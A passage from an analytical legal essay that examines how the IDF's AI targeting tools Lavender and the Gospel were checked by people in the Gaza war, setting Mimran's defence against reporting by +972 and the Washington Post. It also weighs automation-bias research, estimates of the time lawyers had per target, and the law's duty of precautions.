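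It does not meet all of it. People may be unable to tell how the system weighted its signals, since a system of the kind Wolf describes can combine many that are each weak evidence alone. Mimran also writes in the same article that states must be able to "stand behind and explain every decision", which demands much more than functional understanding. An army could meet that standard by attacking only on evidence that would justify the strike even if the software had suggested nothing. Mimran does not state this rule, and it would reduce some of the speed for which armies buy these tools.

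He also never asks for an error rate. Wolf's first precaution in choosing a system's signals is to measure how often they mark civilians or civilian objects as targets. The gain from any further safeguard depends on that rate. Halving the errors would remove ten wrong suggestions from every hundred if the rate were 20 percent, but only one from every two hundred if it were 1 percent. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, wants commanders to have better technical knowledge and enough time to verify. Mimran discusses the pace of AI targeting but proposes no minimum time per target or cap on suggestions per analyst.

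Some evidence suggests that training reduces automation bias. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds or less per image. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong AI advice were counted, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

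Kahn and colleagues also report a doubtful figure, that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. If accurate, it would suggest that training does not reduce excessive distrust. But it probably includes many people who were right the first time and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, yet their 516 cadet rounds are close to the total number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice.

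The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, though West Point cadets differ from the public in more than their training. The bigger limit is that a cadet could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, while an analyst cannot look into a basement. So the experiment gives some support to Mimran's use of simulations against automation bias, but it provides almost no evidence about the black box. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, so people trained in this way may well make good use of a measured error rate if the army gives them one.

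Kahn and colleagues add that training will not help if an army's procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy warrants. Mimran relies on procedures as a safeguard, and for that to work they must reward analysts for rejecting bad suggestions, even when their commander wants more targets.

In 2026, Mimran suggested that AI may help commanders obey the law, but he left the question open "until empirical data will show otherwise". The suggestion is plausible, because a tool that found the new image showing an empty basement could save everyone upstairs. To test it, an army would have to compare how often its analysts, with and without the software, mistake a civilian building for a target, and Mimran cites no such comparison.

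## Whether Israeli targets were checked as Mimran describes

Mimran's defence of the IDF's tools depends on people checking the software's suggestions. On 3 April 2024, +972 and Local Call published allegations by Israeli intelligence officers that people had almost stopped checking Lavender's suggestions in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

### The allegations and the denial

The officers, who spoke anonymously, said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were on it by mistake. The list contained recommendations, so the 3,700 figure is not a count of deaths.

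According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each man before authorising a bombing, just to make sure he was male, and called the human staff a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the system had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Andersin recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that the sources also said the army had widened its definition of a Hamas operative, so police and civil defence workers counted as members.

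The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was simply a database and that the military does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It added that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess each strike individually.

The IDF's reply did not address the reported 20-second checks or the 10% error rate. It mostly described what the directives require, which cannot refute a claim that officers ignored them. The IDF has since said that it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data. However, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

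### The reply from Mimran and Dahan

Mimran and Dahan responded on 20 April. They wrote of the reported 20-second checks and 10% error rate, "If accurate, this is alarming," but argued that +972 had described only a "very preliminary" step. In their account, an intelligence officer who accepts a suggestion sends it to the lawyers and other experts in the target room. The lawyers consider distinction, proportionality and the other rules, and the group sometimes rejects a target, so a careless officer acting alone cannot get anyone killed.

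It is unclear whether the 20-second check came before such a review or replaced it. The phrase "before authorizing a bombing" suggests it was a final check. But Andersin quotes a source who would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", which suggests there were other stages.

Even if a target room reviewed every target, its value would depend on the information in the file. If the file says that a man is a Hamas fighter, a lawyer can decide whether the army may attack him at home with his family. But unless somebody has looked into it, she cannot tell that he is really a police officer using a phone that once belonged to a fighter. Mimran and Dahan say that the reviewers verify facts as well as law, but they do not explain how. They also do not report how often the room rejects a target, which would be the best single measure of what it catches.

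They concede that fast target generation and short reviews may breach the duty of precautions, but they answer that the IDF's "formal" stance "seems to address this concern". This answer is weak because the allegation is that officers departed from the formal procedure.

### What the 2026 account rests on

By 2026 Mimran could draw on a much fuller IDF statement, published in June 2024. It describes a standard operating procedure that binds all intelligence officers. A trained and authorised analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF updated the statement in October 2026, but it still gives no figures for how long checks take, how many targets are rejected or how often the procedure was followed in Gaza,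 and the procedure is not public.

Mimran repeats the rules about the analyst and the intelligence officer almost word for word. Elsewhere he goes further than his sources do:

- He writes that a commander must consider sensor data, "imagery timestamps" and communications intercepts, "as done in the IDF". His footnote leads to a page about an anti-tank missile, and he evidently meant the IDF statement in the footnote before it. In its current version, that statement lists imagery and intercepts as possible sources of intelligence, but it does not mention timestamps or require commanders to go through the underlying data.
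- He writes that legal advisers verify both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack, and cites the IDF's reply to The Guardian. That reply does not mention legal advisers.
- He writes that targets selected with "AI systems" undergo processes that ensure meaningful human involvement. His source is an IDF letter to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, an advocacy group, about the Gospel. Mimran and Dahan had cited the IDF for a separate operational, legal and intelligence approval of the Gospel's suggestions, but the worst allegations concern Lavender.

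Legal review of Lavender's suggestions is the core of Mimran's answer to +972, but the documents he cites give it very little support, since he gives no source for the target room. Journalists have found better evidence of legal review, though it concerns practice before October 7. People who had worked on targeting in earlier wars told The Guardian that a legal adviser signed off each decision to treat a person as a target, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

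### Elliott's arithmetic

In April 2024, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*, a reply on the blog that had published Mimran and Dahan. He thought Mimran and Dahan had correctly described how the process should work, and that the anonymous officers had described how the army actually used the tools.

Elliott's main evidence was the pace of the bombing. The Israeli Air Force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had said that 50 was a "close" estimate of the maximum number of lawyers on rotation at Southern Command. Elliott assumed that some had not yet been called up, that others had different duties, and that the rest worked 12-hour shifts. That left perhaps ten on duty at a time, which he considered generous. With 36 targets an hour, ten lawyers working without breaks would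 have about 17 minutes for each target. Elliott found it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that pace while the country was traumatized and furious.

The 17-minute estimate could easily be wrong. If all 50 lawyers worked on targets in two shifts, they would have had about 42 minutes for each target. If only ten were on duty but half the targets needed no new legal work, they would have had 33 minutes for each of the others.

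The first 100 hours are also a poor test of the AI tools. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that the IDF began the war with a bank of targets compiled over years and turned to the Gospel for more when the bank ran low. Many of the first 3,600 targets had therefore probably passed legal review before the war. By 2 November the IDF had reported 12,000 targets, an average of about 19 an hour since 7 October. With ten lawyers, as Elliott assumes, that allows about half an hour per target.

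Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some targets earlier, but he insists on a new estimate of the likely harm to civilians. He is right, because a lawyer who approved the rocket store in 2022 could not have known who would be sheltering upstairs in October 2023.

Mimran and Dahan described Fire Factory in passing as an "amalgamate" of two phases of targeting: target development, in which intelligence staff establish what or whom the army could attack, and capabilities analysis, in which operations staff match weapons to the target. Elliott also objected to combining these phases. He wants a firewall between them, so that the people who carry out attacks do not also decide whom to attack. He wrote that it would be a serious breakdown if the army fed old targets straight into Fire Factory for a combined check.

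The objection depends heavily on Mimran and Dahan's wording. If the 2023 press accounts are right, Fire Factory works only with approved targets and does not merge the two decisions. But nobody outside the IDF knows how carefully staff re-examined old approvals.

### Cox's reply

Brian Cox, who spent seven years as a US military lawyer, replied in the comments under Elliott's post. He said that a lawyer does not have to review every target, because commanders and staff learn the law too and a large war may produce too many files. He also rejected the firewall, saying that in his experience intelligence and operations staff work side by side, and that separating them would lead to missed opportunities and more danger for civilians. He accused Elliott of alleging mass war crimes on the basis of unnamed sources whose reliability nobody could test.

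Elliott answered that legal review is central to Israel's claims that its air strikes are lawful. He thought most targets in the first week called for the full, deliberate procedure, because Israel had no troops in Gaza to protect on October 8. He said of the firewall that people can share a room and still keep separate duties.

They disagreed less on this last point than their tone suggests. Cox agreed that it would be a problem if the same people developed the intelligence, approved the target and launched the attack. The IDF says the officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them.

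Cox's point about lawyers is probably right as law, but it weakens Mimran's case more than Elliott's. Mimran and Dahan answered the 20-second allegation by pointing to review by lawyers later in the process, and they wanted that review "without exceptions". If some files never reach a lawyer, those cases lack that safeguard. Israel may be stricter than Cox's standard, since RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that Israeli military lawyers must sign off every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Cox also recalls legal reviews in which he raised concerns that prevented civilian casualties.

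### What the Washington Post's sources described

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously, and obtained documents. Its findings support parts of both accounts.

Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a proposed target before it entered the target bank. Three said that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources. These accounts are the best outside support for Mimran's description, but they concern the bank that the IDF had long maintained, so they do not show what happened once the war began.

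The sources described looser checks during the war. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. One source thought halving the work was acceptable in war, but said "they sometimes cut all the work".

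The time needed to vet a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender ranged from three minutes to five hours, so not every check can have taken 20 seconds.

Cox's warning about anonymous sources applies here too, especially to the uncorroborated cases, for which the Post relied on one soldier. Some of the Post's sources may also have spoken to +972, so the two investigations may not be independent. But describing such technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so honest witnesses have reason to stay anonymous. The Post's sources also said things that help the IDF, which makes them somewhat more credible.

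If the soldier is right, then in those cases either the files never reached the target room or its members approved people whom nobody had checked. Either would violate the IDF's rule that Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

The Post also found that analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but that the daily intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. If target-room files also left this out, even a careful lawyer would have had no particular reason to question a suggestion from Lavender. The IDF told the Post that the tools had made targeting more accurate.

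### How many civilians a strike could kill

Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The figures for the later war come from other sources. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies, put the accepted number at about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member, and far more for senior ones. The New York Times reported 20.

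The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses every strike individually. If the limits did rise, though, legal review would not have stopped the change. A lawyer could examine a file as carefully as in 2014 and approve a strike that the army would have refused that year. Mimran does not discuss these ratios in his 2026 article, although they greatly affect what a lawyer's approval is worth.

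The soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used phones connecting to a cell tower to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander for a decision. For the apartment building with thirty residents, 25% would mean seven or eight people. The true number could be thirty, because one building could be full while many others in the district were empty, and young children do not carry phones. The commander might therefore be relying on a badly wrong estimate.

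Mimran told the Post that Western armies must embrace AI to keep up with rivals such as China. He called it a game-changer for pace but not for quality. This is more sceptical than his 2026 article, in which he says AI might improve commanders' decisions.

### The duty of precautions

The law does not set a minimum time for verifying a target, because what is feasible depends on the situation. Schmitt explains in Articles of War that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, while verifying a person who may be taking part in hostilities but is not in a firefight takes far more effort. Much like Mimran and Dahan, he thinks critics of the 20-second check look at one step in isolation. He also says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the tools, and that accepting their output without further assessment would be "especially troubling".

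Andersin takes the stricter view that a 20-second check of whether a target is male can never satisfy the principle of distinction. She is right if that was the only check, but a quick last look could be lawful if other officers had already established that the man was a fighter.

Bo and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey worry more about the process as a whole. They argue that the speed and scale of target production, together with the complexity of the data, can make human judgement impossible or meaningless. Schmitt thinks the speed could also help, because software that finds relevant intelligence faster leaves analysts more time to examine each target. The Post's evidence suggests that in the first weeks the army often used the time saved to attack more targets.

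The law sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be, so a defender of the IDF could plausibly argue that a tool that is right 90% of the time gives an officer reasonable grounds to believe that a man is a fighter. But the duty of precautions also requires the attacker to make any further feasible check that could reveal that the man is a civilian.

More checking seems to have been feasible. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the IDF's target centre. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 men would take 18,500 hours, or about five 12-hour shifts per soldier. Even if only a third of the soldiers worked on Lavender, they could have finished in about 15 shifts each. Some cases need much longer than half an hour, and analysts might have to wait for new intelligence. Still, the gap between 20 seconds and half an hour is too large for a staff shortage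 alone to explain.

Not every case was urgent. Membership of an armed group usually changes more slowly than a man's location, so analysts could have verified membership before anyone tracked him to his home. The sources' accounts of late and superficial checks are therefore hard to reconcile with the duty.

It is less clear whether the cut from two human sources to one breached the duty. One recent report from someone who knows the man may be better than two old ones. But if analysts had already entered that report into Lavender, it would not be independent confirmation. Attacking a man at home with no corroboration would almost certainly breach the duty.

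Schmitt points out that Israel would be responsible for such attacks even if the soldiers had disobeyed orders. Individual guilt is harder to establish. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible when AI leads people into a targeting mistake. In the cases the Post describes, investigators would obviously look at the soldiers who skipped the checks. But an analyst who followed the new one-source rule was obeying the army's procedure, so investigators would also have to ask who introduced the rule and what that person knew about Lavender's errors.
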